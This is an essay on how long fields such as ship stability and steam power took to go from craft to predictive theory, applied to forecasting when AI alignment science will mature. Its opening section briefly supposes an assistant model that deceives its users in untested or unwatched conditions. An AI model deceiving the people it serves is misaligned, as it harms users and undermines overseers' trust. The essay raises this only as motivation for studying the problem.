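# How long engineering fields took to go from craft to predictive theory, and what that suggests for AI alignment

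## What the question means and why people ask it of AI

Many technologies were in daily use for decades before anyone had a theory of how they worked. Steam engines pumped water out of mines long before there was a science of heat and work, and smiths hardened steel without knowing what went on inside it. Theories later let designers in these fields calculate what their predecessors had learned by building things and breaking them. The time this took varied widely, and in some fields people died in failures that nobody could yet predict. AI researchers have argued for years about whether their field is repeating this history. The answer matters a lot for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking.

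### Craft and predictive theory

A carpenter who has put up a hundred bookshelves knows from experience that a pine board 80 centimetres long will hold a row of books without sagging much, and he is seldom wrong about boards like that. He will probably say that a 160-centimetre board of the same thickness would sag badly, but he can't say how badly. An engineer can calculate it with the beam formula. When books fill the whole shelf, the sag grows with the fourth power of the length, so a board twice as long sags sixteen times as much. She can also work out, before anyone cuts the wood, that making the longer board about two and a half times as thick would reduce the sag to that of the shorter one.

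The carpenter has craft, which is practice guided by experience, rules of thumb and trial and error, without a theory that predicts results. The engineer has a predictive theory, a tested account that lets a designer calculate how a new design will behave before building it. Craft can be superb within the range of what people have already tried, but it becomes unreliable at the edge of that range, where ambitious builders like to work. Gavranović (2024) makes the same contrast in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the mathematics of AI. He notes that people have always stacked rocks, but only in the last hundred years or so did materials science and structural calculation let them build skyscrapers. He places present-day AI at the rock-stacking stage, with plenty of recipes but no equivalent of the periodic table from which to predict new ones.

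### What a mature science of alignment would do

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose a design and data, run a training process that adjusts the numbers, and then examine how the resulting system behaves. They do not write its behaviour line by line.

This leaves a gap in knowledge that *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes in physicists' terms. We understand a network at the smallest scale, because anyone can list the arithmetic steps that turn an input into an output. We lack a large-scale account of why the network computes one function and not another. Steam posed the opposite problem, since engineers could measure its pressure and temperature while scientists still disputed whether its molecules existed.

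The large-scale account is the one that matters for alignment. Suppose a company is about to release a model as an assistant for accountants. It can run ten thousand trial conversations and count how often the model misleads its user. That count is the same kind of evidence as the carpenter's hundred shelves. Customers will then use the model in conditions the trial didn't cover, such as jobs that last for weeks, jobs shared with other AI systems, and jobs where the model has good reason to think nobody is watching.

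Alignment science tries to explain, measure and predict whether an AI system is aligned. If the field were mature, an engineer could state before release that in those untested conditions the model will deceive its users in, say, two to five of every million conversations. Later counts would fall inside her ranges about as often as she had said they would. She could also name a change in training that would halve the rate. Researchers cannot yet make statements like these.

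### The quarrel over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper that had lasted well. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy," as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. The field had collected many tricks that worked, but its members understood few of them. In a passage that Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reproduces, he wrote that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but people were now building systems that govern health care and civil debate, and he wanted those to rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge".

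Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook and had helped to invent modern neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that engineering artefacts have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, the computer before computer science. He argued that this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and turn to a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

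He also thought the demand for theory had already done damage. By his account, the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed. He said that blaming engineers for the missing theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", the physicists who later explained the engine Watt had improved.

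Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their tone suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed the work up, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they chiefly meant better experiments, and that they did not want the field to slow down. LeCun made some concessions in the abstract of a 2019 talk, printed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) agenda. He described trial and error as legitimate but inefficient, and set the field the task of finding "the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence", but added that general theories have limited practical implications.

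Others have drawn different lessons from the same history. Quanta Magazine (2021) sided with LeCun, pointing out that the laws of thermodynamics became clear only after a long and confusing period of tinkering with engines. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a cryptography teacher, counts codes from before Claude Shannon's mathematics as another example of alchemy.

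Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, rejects the comparison altogether. He argues that past engineering relied on natural science that people already understood, which is why the same theory works for damming a stream or a great river, and that large language models have no such basis. He is right about modern dams, but the builders of early steam engines had no such theory, so his contrast between AI and all earlier engineering is too sharp.

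LeCun's list holds up better, but it settles less than he wanted. It shows that the technologies came before their theories, but not how long the theories took. A gap of ten years would make his reply to Rahimi reassuring, but a gap of a century, during which the technology spread into hospitals and power stations, would support Rahimi. The list also includes only technologies for which a theory eventually developed.

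Alignment researchers often describe their position in different terms, borrowed from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that a whole research community accepts as the model for further work, as students of light once accepted Newton's *Opticks*. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools each start again from the foundations and cannot agree on which facts are worth collecting. The study of electricity was in this state in the early eighteenth century.

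People who work on AI safety call their own field pre-paradigmatic. The description seems fair, since they disagree about what would show that a system is aligned and about how much experiments on today's models reveal about later ones. But it is a weak guide to how long a predictive theory will take, because Kuhn gave no typical length for the pre-paradigmatic stage, and a field may agree on a framework long before designers can calculate anything useful with it.

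### Looking at past cases first

Most problems look unique to the people working on them. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat problems this way and to neglect the statistics of the past. Some alignment researchers would say that no past field can help much with the timing, because theirs has to prevent failures in machines that do not exist yet. They may be right, but they may also be showing the same tendency.

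Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking the team, after about a year, to write down how much longer they needed. Their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been like the others, realised that about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost interest. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke, but his point is that the first answers were not even close.

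The team based those first guesses on the plan, the chapters already written and the obstacles it could foresee. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called this the inside view. The outside view begins with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to serve as a starting point for a forecast. The forecaster finds the base rate, which is how often or how fast the thing in question happened in those cases, and only then looks at the details of her own case.

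In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explain why the order matters. A plan finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and each possible mishap looks unlikely on its own. But if there are ten independent mishaps, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 per cent. People overlook this combined risk when they look at a plan. Adding a margin for delay rarely corrects the error, because the new estimate stays too close to the first guess.

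Their correction is a short piece of arithmetic. The forecaster takes the average of the reference class, makes her own estimate from the details, and asks how well estimates of that sort have matched outcomes in the past, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Then:

corrected estimate = class average + accuracy × (own estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and his accuracy is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. A second formula gives the range around the estimate. Under standard statistical assumptions, a forecaster with an accuracy of 0.4 can justify a range only 8 per cent narrower than someone who knows only the class. Nobody has a track record of predicting when sciences mature, so by this reasoning a forecast for alignment should stay near the historical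 average and keep most of the historical spread. Kahneman and Tversky warned that no one had yet tested their procedure systematically.

Planners of large construction projects took it up. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of about 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads, with no improvement in 70 years of data. His method, reference-class forecasting, is to choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. The class for British roads held 172 completed projects, 80 per cent of which had overrun by 32 per cent or less. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore budgets £132 million for a road estimated at £100 million, without having to predict specific problems.

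The forecast depends heavily on which class is chosen. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) puts the mean overrun of nuclear power plants at 120 per cent and that of the Olympic Games at 159 per cent, so a forecaster who classed a reactor with roads would be badly misled. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Designers of fusion power stations have this problem because there is no past fleet to compare with. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they assemble mixed classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects.

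A harder objection comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method. They describe some questions as "essentially unique", with little or no past data to draw on, and one of their examples is the date by which medicine will have an effective cure for leukaemia. Predicting when alignment science will mature seems much more like that than like predicting the cost of a motorway.

They also suggest a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but quite easy to compare by percentage overrun. Similarly, steam power, brewing and aviation have little in common, but each has a year when people began to rely on it and a year when someone could first calculate the behaviour that mattered. A forecaster can compare the number of years between those two dates across fields.

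Forecasting alignment from this pattern means dating the past transitions by one rule, then using the same rule to place alignment among them. The next step is to calculate how much longer a predictive theory would take if alignment were typical of these fields, and to adjust that figure for the ways AI research differs from the work of Watt's contemporaries. How far to trust the result, and whether safety has to wait for the theory at all, are matters of judgment.

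## How to choose the cases and date the change

People who believe that theory always lags behind practice could easily list ten technologies that support their view, and so could people who believe the reverse. LeCun chose his examples to make a point, so they can't show how often machines come before theories. The way to avoid this bias is to write the rule for including cases before looking up how long each one took, and then to keep every case that meets it.

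A technology qualifies as a case if it meets three conditions. People must have relied on it in regular service, not just in demonstrations. Its failures must have killed people or caused serious financial losses, so that somebody had a reason to want a theory. Enough records must survive to establish what practitioners could calculate, and when. A technology can qualify however long its theory took to arrive, and even if it still has none. Nuclear reactors qualify, for example, even though physicists could calculate a good deal about them before anyone built one.

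The need for records biases the sample toward dangerous technologies, because shipwrecks and explosions lead to inquiries, and inquiries leave transcripts that make the change easier to date. This bias is probably tolerable in a comparison with alignment, where the worry is also about dangerous failures, but the cases don't represent engineering as a whole.

One machine can also provide more than one case. Different theories explain how much fuel a steam engine uses and why its boiler bursts, so the two need separate dates. They are not independent evidence, though, since many of the same people worked on both.

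### Four dates

First use is the year a technology, or the demanding form of it, enters regular service. Order books, sales and commissioning records usually establish the year. Sound explanation is the year someone publishes a largely correct account of why the technology works or fails. The account must be published because other engineers can't use what stays in a private notebook. A fair test of "largely correct" is whether later engineers still use the account within known limits.

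A field reaches usable prediction in the year a practitioner can first calculate the behaviour that matters from published theory. The best evidence is a dated calculation by someone other than the theorist, made before the event it concerns. Routine use comes when such calculation is normal in training, codes or design offices. Textbooks and insurers' rules help to date routine use, as does court testimony after an accident about what people knew. The transition time runs from first use to usable prediction unless otherwise stated.

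Historians often disagree about dates because they are dating different events. *HMS Captain Part 2* (2021), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, puts the first serious mathematical work on ship stability at around 1860. The naval architect Edward Reed, in *A Treatise on the Stability of Ships* (1885), credits French investigators with it more than a century earlier. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we date explanation and practice separately, because Reed describes the explanation and the blog mostly describes British practice.

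Where there is still real disagreement about a date, it is better to keep both dates and give the gap as a range, because a midpoint would look more exact than the evidence allows. For example, if an explanation dates from between 1746 and 1798, and routine use from between 1871 and 1884, the gap is between 73 years (1871 − 1798) and 138 years (1884 − 1746).

### What keeps a ship upright

Ship stability is a good case for testing the method, because the mathematics is simple and the dates are awkward. A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes upwards through the centre of buoyancy, the centre of the hull's underwater volume. When the ship heels, more of the hull goes under on the low side, so the centre of buoyancy shifts that way and the two forces no longer act along the same vertical line. The horizontal distance between their lines is the righting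 arm. Multiplied by the ship's weight, it gives the moment that turns the ship back upright.

The French mathematician Pierre Bouguer published a way to calculate this for small heels in 1746. A vertical line through the shifted centre of buoyancy crosses the ship's centreline at a point he called the metacentre, which hardly moves while the heel stays small. The metacentric height is the distance of the metacentre above the centre of gravity. If it is positive, as The Contact Patch's *floating upright* explains, the ship comes back after a small disturbance. With all heights measured from the keel:

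metacentric height = height of centre of buoyancy + I/V − height of centre of gravity

righting arm ≈ metacentric height × sine of the heel angle

V is the underwater volume. I measures how widely the hull's waterline area spreads to either side, and it grows with the cube of the breadth.

For example, suppose a box-shaped barge is 12 metres wide and floats 3 metres deep, with its centre of gravity 4 metres above the bottom. Its centre of buoyancy is 1.5 metres above the bottom, and I/V, the second moment of the waterplane area divided by the displaced volume, is 4 metres. The metacentric height is therefore 1.5 + 4 − 4 = 1.5 metres, and at a heel of 5 degrees the righting arm is about 13 centimetres.

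When a ship heeled too easily, shipwrights nailed extra planking along the waterline. The formula explains why this craft remedy worked. Thirty centimetres of extra width on each side of the barge raises I by about 16 per cent and the metacentric height from 1.5 to roughly 2.1 metres, if the added weight is small.

All this holds only for small heels. Once the edge of the deck goes under, the hull gains little further buoyancy on that side, and the righting arm soon begins to shrink. The angle at which this happens depends on freeboard, the height of the deck above the water, which Bouguer's formula doesn't include. Two barges with the dimensions above and the same centre of gravity have the same metacentric height whether their sides rise 1 metre above the water or 3. But the deck edge goes under at about 9 degrees on the low barge and about 27 on the high one.

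George Atwood, an English mathematician, dealt with large heels in 1798. He compared the wedge of hull that goes under water with the wedge that comes out on the other side:

righting arm = (v × h)/V − d × sine of the heel angle

Here v is the volume of either wedge, h is the horizontal distance between their centres, and d is the height of the centre of gravity above the upright ship's centre of buoyancy. Reed called the method perfectly sound. It was also very laborious, because hulls are curved and the wedges have to be calculated again at each angle. Plotting the results for many angles gives a curve of stability.

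### HMS *Captain*

In 1870 the Royal Navy had two new ironclads, each with guns in rotating turrets and a full set of sails. Reed, then the navy's chief constructor, had designed *Monarch*, which had high sides. The low-sided *Captain* was the idea of Cowper Coles, a naval officer who had won over the press and Parliament. Reed and his superior had objected to *Captain*'s design. The ship was then built more than 700 tons overweight, which cut its freeboard from the planned 8 feet to about 6½. Its centre of gravity also rose by about ten inches during construction, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The turret ship HMS 'Captain'*.

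Up to a heel of about 16 degrees *Captain* was slightly the stiffer of the two ships. Beyond that the comparison changed completely:

| | *Captain* | *Monarch* |
|---|---|---|
| Freeboard | about 6½ feet | about 14 feet |
| Heel at which the righting arm is greatest | 21° | 40° |
| Greatest righting arm | nearly 11 inches | about 22 inches |
| Safe steady wind pressure under all plain sail, in pounds per square foot | 1.59 | 5.42 |

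*Captain*'s righting arm vanished at 54½ degrees. The wind pressures come from an Admiralty committee that sat after the disaster, and the physicist William Rankine calculated them. Reed reports a valid objection that Rankine's method allowed for squalls twice, so the absolute figures are probably too cautious. The committee still considered the method sound for comparing two ships. Reed had an obvious interest in the result, but the minister who appointed the committee had backed Coles, and many people saw its appointment as an attack on Reed.

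Reed worked out what would happen if a squall struck both ships while they were sailing at a steady heel of 14 degrees, as *Captain* was a few hours before its loss. A sudden wind strong enough to hold *Monarch* at 20 degrees would first swing it to about 26, where its righting arm would be large enough to push it back, and it would then settle at 20. The same gust would carry *Captain* to 34 degrees with energy left over. The ship's righting arm would already be shrinking by then, so it would keep going and capsize. Reed reckoned that *Captain* could have safely heeled more than 20 degrees if the wind had risen slowly.

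It capsized off Cape Finisterre soon after midnight on 7 September 1870. About 480 men died, including Coles, and 18 survived.

Nobody had calculated the ship's stability when it was designed, according to Naval Gazing. The builders asked for an inclining experiment, in which a crew moves a known weight across the deck and measures the heel:

metacentric height = (weight moved × distance) ÷ (ship's weight × tangent of the heel angle)

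If moving 20 tons 40 feet across a 7,700-ton ship heels it by 2 degrees, its metacentric height is about 3 feet. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Captain (1869)* dates the ship's inclining experiment to 29 July 1870. The calculations took nearly a month, and the ship sailed in the meantime. A parliamentary question in Hansard's *HC Deb 12 July 1877 vol 235 c1181* refers to a curve of stability for *Captain* with a report dated 23 August 1870, fifteen days before the ship sank.

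So the calculation existed, but hardly anyone at sea could have used it. *The loss of HMS Captain in 1870* reprints the *Times* reports of the evidence at the court martial. Lieutenant Ernest Rice, who had watched the ship's trials for the Admiralty, was asked if he had formed an opinion of the angle of greatest stability. "Not from calculation, only from hearsay," he replied, and put it between 7 and 12 degrees, when the true figure was 21. A witness from another ship had read in published lectures that there was an angle of heel from which *Captain* could not recover. That ship's navigating lieutenant thought *Captain* could carry more sail than their own ship in such weather, and would not have feared for its safety.

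### How long did it take?

How long a field took to go from craft to predictive theory depends on the starting date and the change being measured. People have used boats for thousands of years, but a sensible starting point for ship design is around 1500, when warships with heavy guns firing through ports cut low in their sides came into use. These ships were demanding to design because a moderate heel could flood them through the open ports.

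Several dates could mark the end of the transition. The French navy required its constructors to calculate the metacentre from 1765. In 1863 Dargnies, an engineer in Marseilles, was calculating stability at many angles and for several loadings. The British Admiralty began to draw curves of stability in 1867 or 1868, after Reed received proposals to put sails on low-sided ships. British builders of merchant steamers adopted the fuller calculations later, and several published their methods in 1884.

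| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Warships with gunports, about 1500 | Bouguer's metacentre, 1746 | about 245 |
| Warships with gunports, about 1500 | Atwood's method, 1798, or Admiralty curves, 1867–68 | about 300 to 370 |
| Bouguer's metacentre, 1746 | French navy's requirement, 1765 | 19 |
| Bouguer's metacentre, 1746 | Admiralty curves, 1867–68 | 121 to 122 |
| Atwood's method, 1798 | Dargnies's calculations, 1863 | 65 |
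| Admiralty curves, 1867–68 | British papers on merchant steamers, 1884 | 16 to 17 |

These durations all describe the same field, and the longest, at up to 370 years, is more than twenty times the shortest. The behaviour that mattered for *Captain* was capsizing in a gust, which involves large angles of heel, so the standard definition gives a transition time of 300 to 370 years. The range is wide because it is debatable whether a working design office could have used Atwood's laborious calculations.

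I'd be wrong to treat that as a typical wait.

The calculus that Bouguer relied on did not exist for nearly two of those centuries, so the figure reflects the state of mathematics as much as how hard ships are to analyze. It also poorly describes what went wrong in 1870. For the low-sided sailing turret ship, a new form in the 1860s, the theory was ready before *Captain* entered service, but the navy did not use it routinely.

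### Degrees of understanding

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls what people know about why a technique works its epistemic base. The width of this base is a useful way to describe the ground between craft and theory. At the narrow end, people know only that the technique works. Mokyr argues that techniques with a narrow base tend to stop improving, because their users can't tell which changes are worth trying or how to adapt when conditions change. The shipwright's extra planking had a narrow base. It steadied many ships, but knowing that it worked gave shipwrights no warning about low freeboard.

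A person can use a technique without knowing the theory behind it. By the 1880s the naval architect Francis Elgar was telling shipowners how much ballast an empty steamer needed and how much space between decks to leave unfilled with a given cargo. A captain who followed these instructions was using rules of thumb, but Elgar had derived them from stability calculations.

Engineering knowledge doesn't all come from science, either. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, collected examples in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In one, William Durand and Everett Lesley spent about ten years from 1916 testing model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford. Existing theory was not good enough for choosing a propeller, so they varied the shape systematically and published the measurements. Designers could then predict how a propeller would perform within the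 tested range, without a full explanation of the airflow.

Craft and predictive theory are the ends of a scale, and engineers can make usable predictions before they have a sound explanation. A date for the change means little unless we also say which question engineers could answer by then. Even in 1885, Reed thought nobody had a satisfactory way to determine how far a ship could safely roll in waves.

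### Ways to get the wrong answer

Long delays make good stories, so the same few slow cases keep turning up in arguments about AI and alchemy. If a list includes no technology whose theory came early, that is a sign that it was drawn from such stories. Adding fast cases, such as nuclear reactors, partly corrects the bias. Recalculating the average delay without the most famous case also helps, because it shows how much the average depends on that case.

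Starting the count in antiquity makes the wait even longer. A theory of ship stability took about ten thousand years if the count starts with the first dugout canoes. When the total depends almost entirely on the starting date, as it does here, the remedy is to start with the form of the technology for which the lack of a theory caused serious problems.

Hindsight usually has the opposite effect and makes the date too early. Historians call this Whig history, which *Engineering Empires*, a set of NYU lecture notes, describes as history from the winning side that values the past only where it resembles the present. A modern reader who finds the metacentre in Bouguer's book may credit him with the whole modern theory, although Reed thought Bouguer had extended his idea too hastily and credited Atwood with the theory for large angles of heel. Reed can also get too much credit. In 1866 he correctly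 warned that *Captain* would be too heavy and its centre of gravity too high, but he was relying on expert judgment, not a calculated stability curve. An early date with no calculation from the time to support it is a sign of this error.

Counting only the fields that matured is the hardest error to see, because nothing in the table shows that cases are missing. In 1840 the engineer Hermann von Jacobi told the British Association that builders of electromagnetic engines had worked largely by trial, and that even machines built on the known laws of stationary magnets disappointed once they had to move. Electric motors later acquired a good theory, so they appear in histories of successful engineering. Isambard Kingdom Brunel gave up his carbon dioxide engine in 1833 after nearly ten years of work, so those histories leave it out. The admission rule would also exclude it, because it never entered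 service.

General anaesthesia is a more troublesome omission. Surgeons have relied on it since 1846, and more than 170 years later researchers were still arguing about how it produces unconsciousness. Anaesthetists can calculate doses well, so the field has usable prediction, but we know only the minimum time it will have waited for a sound explanation. Leaving out such censored cases makes the typical wait look too short. Favouring famous slow cases has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

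## Steam engines and thermodynamics

The steam engine is the best-known item on LeCun's list, and it easily qualifies as a case because mine owners relied on it from 1712, its coal bill could decide whether a mine made money, and its builders left good records. They most wanted to predict fuel use: how much work an engine would do per bushel of coal, and how much a design change would save. Boiler explosions are a separate case.

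### Newcomen and Watt

Thomas Newcomen, a dealer in iron goods from Dartmouth, built his engine near Birmingham in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. A heavy beam rocked on a pivot, with pump rods hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston to the top of its cylinder while steam from a boiler filled the space below. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum. Air pressure drove the piston down and lifted the pump rods. The steam did hardly any pushing. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* reports that the first piston was 21 inches across and that the engine gave about six horsepower at 14 strokes a minute.

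By 1769 there were almost 600 of these engines, by the University of Houston's count, and they were very wasteful. Each jet of water chilled the cylinder as well as the steam, so fresh steam had to reheat the metal before it could fill the space. Collieries could tolerate the waste because they had coal on site, but the tin and copper mines of Cornwall had to pay much more for theirs.

John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of the day, used experiments to reduce the waste. In 1765 he designed a small test engine and worked out improvements to its seals and valves. His full-sized engine for the Wheal Busy mine in Cornwall, finished in 1775, produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 for its two predecessors combined. It burned roughly 60 per cent as much coal, according to Technics History's *James Watt, Instrument Maker*. Smeaton had no theory of heat to guide him, and he kept Newcomen's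 basic design.

In 1763 James Watt, the instrument maker at Glasgow's university, was working on a teaching model of a Newcomen engine that kept stopping after a few strokes. He found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because most of it condensed on the cold metal. He also found that a pound of steam could bring six pounds of well water to boiling point as it condensed. Astonished, he asked his friend Joseph Black, a professor at the university, to explain it. Black had recently discovered that water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, without getting any hotter, and he called this latent heat. In modern figures, a kilogram of steam gives up about 540 kilocalories when it condenses, enough to bring six kilograms of well water to boiling point at about 90 kilocalories each.

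Watt needed the cylinder to stay hot, to avoid wasting steam, but also to be cold enough to make a good vacuum. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, joined to the cylinder by a pipe and always kept cold. He patented this separate condenser in 1769. The engine could not go into service yet, because steam leaked past the piston until 1775, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson bored a cylinder accurate to about a tenth of an inch. Two years later Watt built an engine at Wheal Busy, and it pumped more water than a traditional engine for a third of the fuel cost. *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* (Baracca, 2023) puts the saving at 75 per cent after all of Watt's later improvements.

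### What the builders misunderstood

Watt thought about heat, but most engine builders after him thought about pressure. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* attributes this to the engine's appearance, since the visible piston and rocking beam resembled a waterwheel at work and the fire was out of sight. Many of the builders had also worked on waterwheels.

Watt's patent called for keeping the cylinder as hot as the steam that entered it, using a wooden case and a surrounding jacket of steam. Yet throughout the first half of the nineteenth century, builders insulated their cylinders or left them bare as they pleased, according to Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*. To builders who thought in terms of pressure, a steam jacket would have looked wasteful, because its steam never pushed a piston. High-pressure engines added to the confusion because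 they worked well without a condenser, so cold seemed to have no part in the process.

Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer, made a more expensive mistake. He wanted to expand high-pressure steam first in a small cylinder and then in a large one, and to choose their sizes he had to know how much steam expands as its pressure falls. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before reaching atmospheric pressure, and likewise that steam at 30 pounds would expand to 30 times its volume. He was measuring pressure above that of the atmosphere, which is about 14.7 pounds. Steam at his 20 pounds therefore starts at a total pressure of 34.7 pounds and ends at 14.7, and by the ordinary gas rule (half the pressure, twice the volume) it expands to only about 2.4 times its volume.

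Woolf therefore made his high-pressure cylinder far too small, and it passed on too little steam to work the large one. He trusted his law and looked for a leak in the pistons, but there was none. After years of trial and error, he built an engine more economical than Watt's, and his former partner sold a number of them in France. In Cornwall, other engineers got even better results by making small improvements to Watt's single-cylinder engine, and Woolf gave up the two-cylinder design after 1824.

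As with HMS *Captain*, a good enough theory existed and the man who needed it did not use it, so the lack of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, does not explain this. Robert Boyle had published the gas rule in the 1660s, and a 1797 encyclopaedia article by Watt's friend John Robison described how to add up the pressure of expanding steam with logarithms.

Watt's company, Boulton & Watt, also had an excellent measuring instrument. In 1796 John Southern, an assistant there, fixed a pencil to the cylinder's pressure gauge and used the piston's motion to slide a sheet of paper back and forth beneath it. Each cycle drew a closed loop, with pressure on the vertical axis and the piston's position on the horizontal. Work is force times distance, so the area of the loop was proportional to the work the engine did in a cycle. The firm kept the device secret. An engineer could use it to measure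 how much work an existing engine got from its steam, but not to predict how much more a better engine might get.

### Carnot's limit

Sadi Carnot, a young French army officer trained as an engineer, took up that question in a short book published in 1824. In a passage that Baracca quotes, he complained that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance", and he asked whether improvement had any limit.

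Carnot found the answer by taking the comparison with a waterwheel further than the builders had. Like most physicists of his time, he thought heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, that nobody could create or destroy. In his account, the fluid dropped from a hot boiler to a cold condenser and did work on the way, as water does when it falls over a wheel. Heat that passes directly from a hot body to a colder one without moving anything is wasted, like water that falls past the wheel.

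The best possible engine, then, never lets two things at different temperatures touch. Carnot imagined one with air in a cylinder, working in four steps:

1. The air touches the hot body and expands slowly, taking in heat while its temperature stays the same.
2. The air expands further, touching neither body, until it has cooled to the temperature of the cold one.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston slowly compresses it, and it gives up heat.
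4. The piston compresses the air further, again out of contact with both bodies, until it is as hot as at the start.

Each step can also run backwards, so that the machine uses work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. No real engine is reversible in this sense, because heat flows only when there is a difference in temperature. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the idea of a reversible process internally contradictory, since the process has to be in perfect balance and still move. Carnot had already answered this difficulty by saying that the temperature difference can be as small as one likes.

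Textbooks now write his limit like this:

greatest efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

An engine's efficiency is the share of the incoming heat that it turns into work. In a perfect engine, the ratio of heat thrown away to heat taken in is Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the temperatures of the cold and hot bodies on the absolute scale (degrees Celsius plus 273). The rest of the heat becomes work, so the efficiency is 1 − Tc/Th.

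High-pressure steam saves fuel because it is hotter. A low-pressure engine of Watt's kind, with steam at 108°C and a condenser at 40°C, can turn at most 1 − 313/381, or about 18 per cent, of the heat it takes in into work. With steam at 188°C, the limit rises to 1 − 313/461, or about 32 per cent.

The formula can give a very different answer from a calculation based on pressure. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered high-pressure engines, once asked the mathematician Davies Giddy what he would lose by blowing used steam into the air instead of condensing it. Giddy immediately answered that he would lose one atmosphere of pressure, and later recalled that he "never saw a man more delighted" (quoted in Crawford 2018). Giddy was right about the force on the piston, and with steam at eight atmospheres the loss would be an eighth. But in fuel terms, Trevithick was giving up nearly half of what a perfect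 engine could have done. Steam at that pressure is at about 171°C, and Carnot pointed out that releasing it into the air is equivalent to having a condenser at 100°C, which lowers the limit on efficiency from about 30 per cent to 16. Trevithick often had good reason to accept this loss, since an engine without a condenser was small and cheap enough to put on wheels.

### How Carnot could be right about the limit and wrong about heat

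Carnot could not have written the formula because he had no absolute scale of temperature and his book assumed that all the heat entering an engine leaves it at the lower temperature. But his central claim is still correct: no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whatever substance it uses.

Carnot's proof went roughly as follows. Suppose a reversible engine gets 20 units of work from 100 units of heat, and a rival engine gets 25. The rival can use 20 of its 25 units of work to drive the reversible engine backwards. If heat is indestructible, this returns all 100 units of heat to the boiler, and the only net change is 5 units of spare work. Repeating the process would produce unlimited work from nothing, which he rightly thought impossible.

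But an engine uses up some of its heat in producing work. The rival turns 25 units of heat into work and sends only 75 to the condenser, and the reversed engine then takes 80 out. The 5 spare units of work come from the 5 units of heat that the condenser has lost, not from nothing, so Carnot's contradiction disappears.

Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) in 1851 proved Carnot's result again from a new assumption. Thomson's version says, roughly, that no engine can do work merely by cooling something that is already colder than everything around it. The rival engine would do this, so it cannot exist. Carnot's own proof needed caloric and took 26 years to repair. Baracca's argument that Carnot never needed a particular theory of heat, because the comparison with falling water was enough, therefore holds for Carnot's conclusion but not for his proof.

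The mistake also led Carnot to overestimate how much work heat could do. In Carnot and Thomson's *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, which reprints Carnot's book with Thomson's 1849 account of it, Carnot estimates that burning a kilogram of carbon could raise at most 3,920 tonnes of water by one metre. He thought the best engines achieved a twentieth of this. Converting all the carbon's heat into work would raise only about 3,000 tonnes, so his maximum was some 30 per cent more than the energy in the fuel.

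He later changed his mind about heat. In his notes, he described it as a motion of particles and calculated how much work a given amount of heat is equivalent to, which would have lowered the ceiling to about 2,600 tonnes. Engineers could not use this work until his family published the notes, long after his death in 1832.

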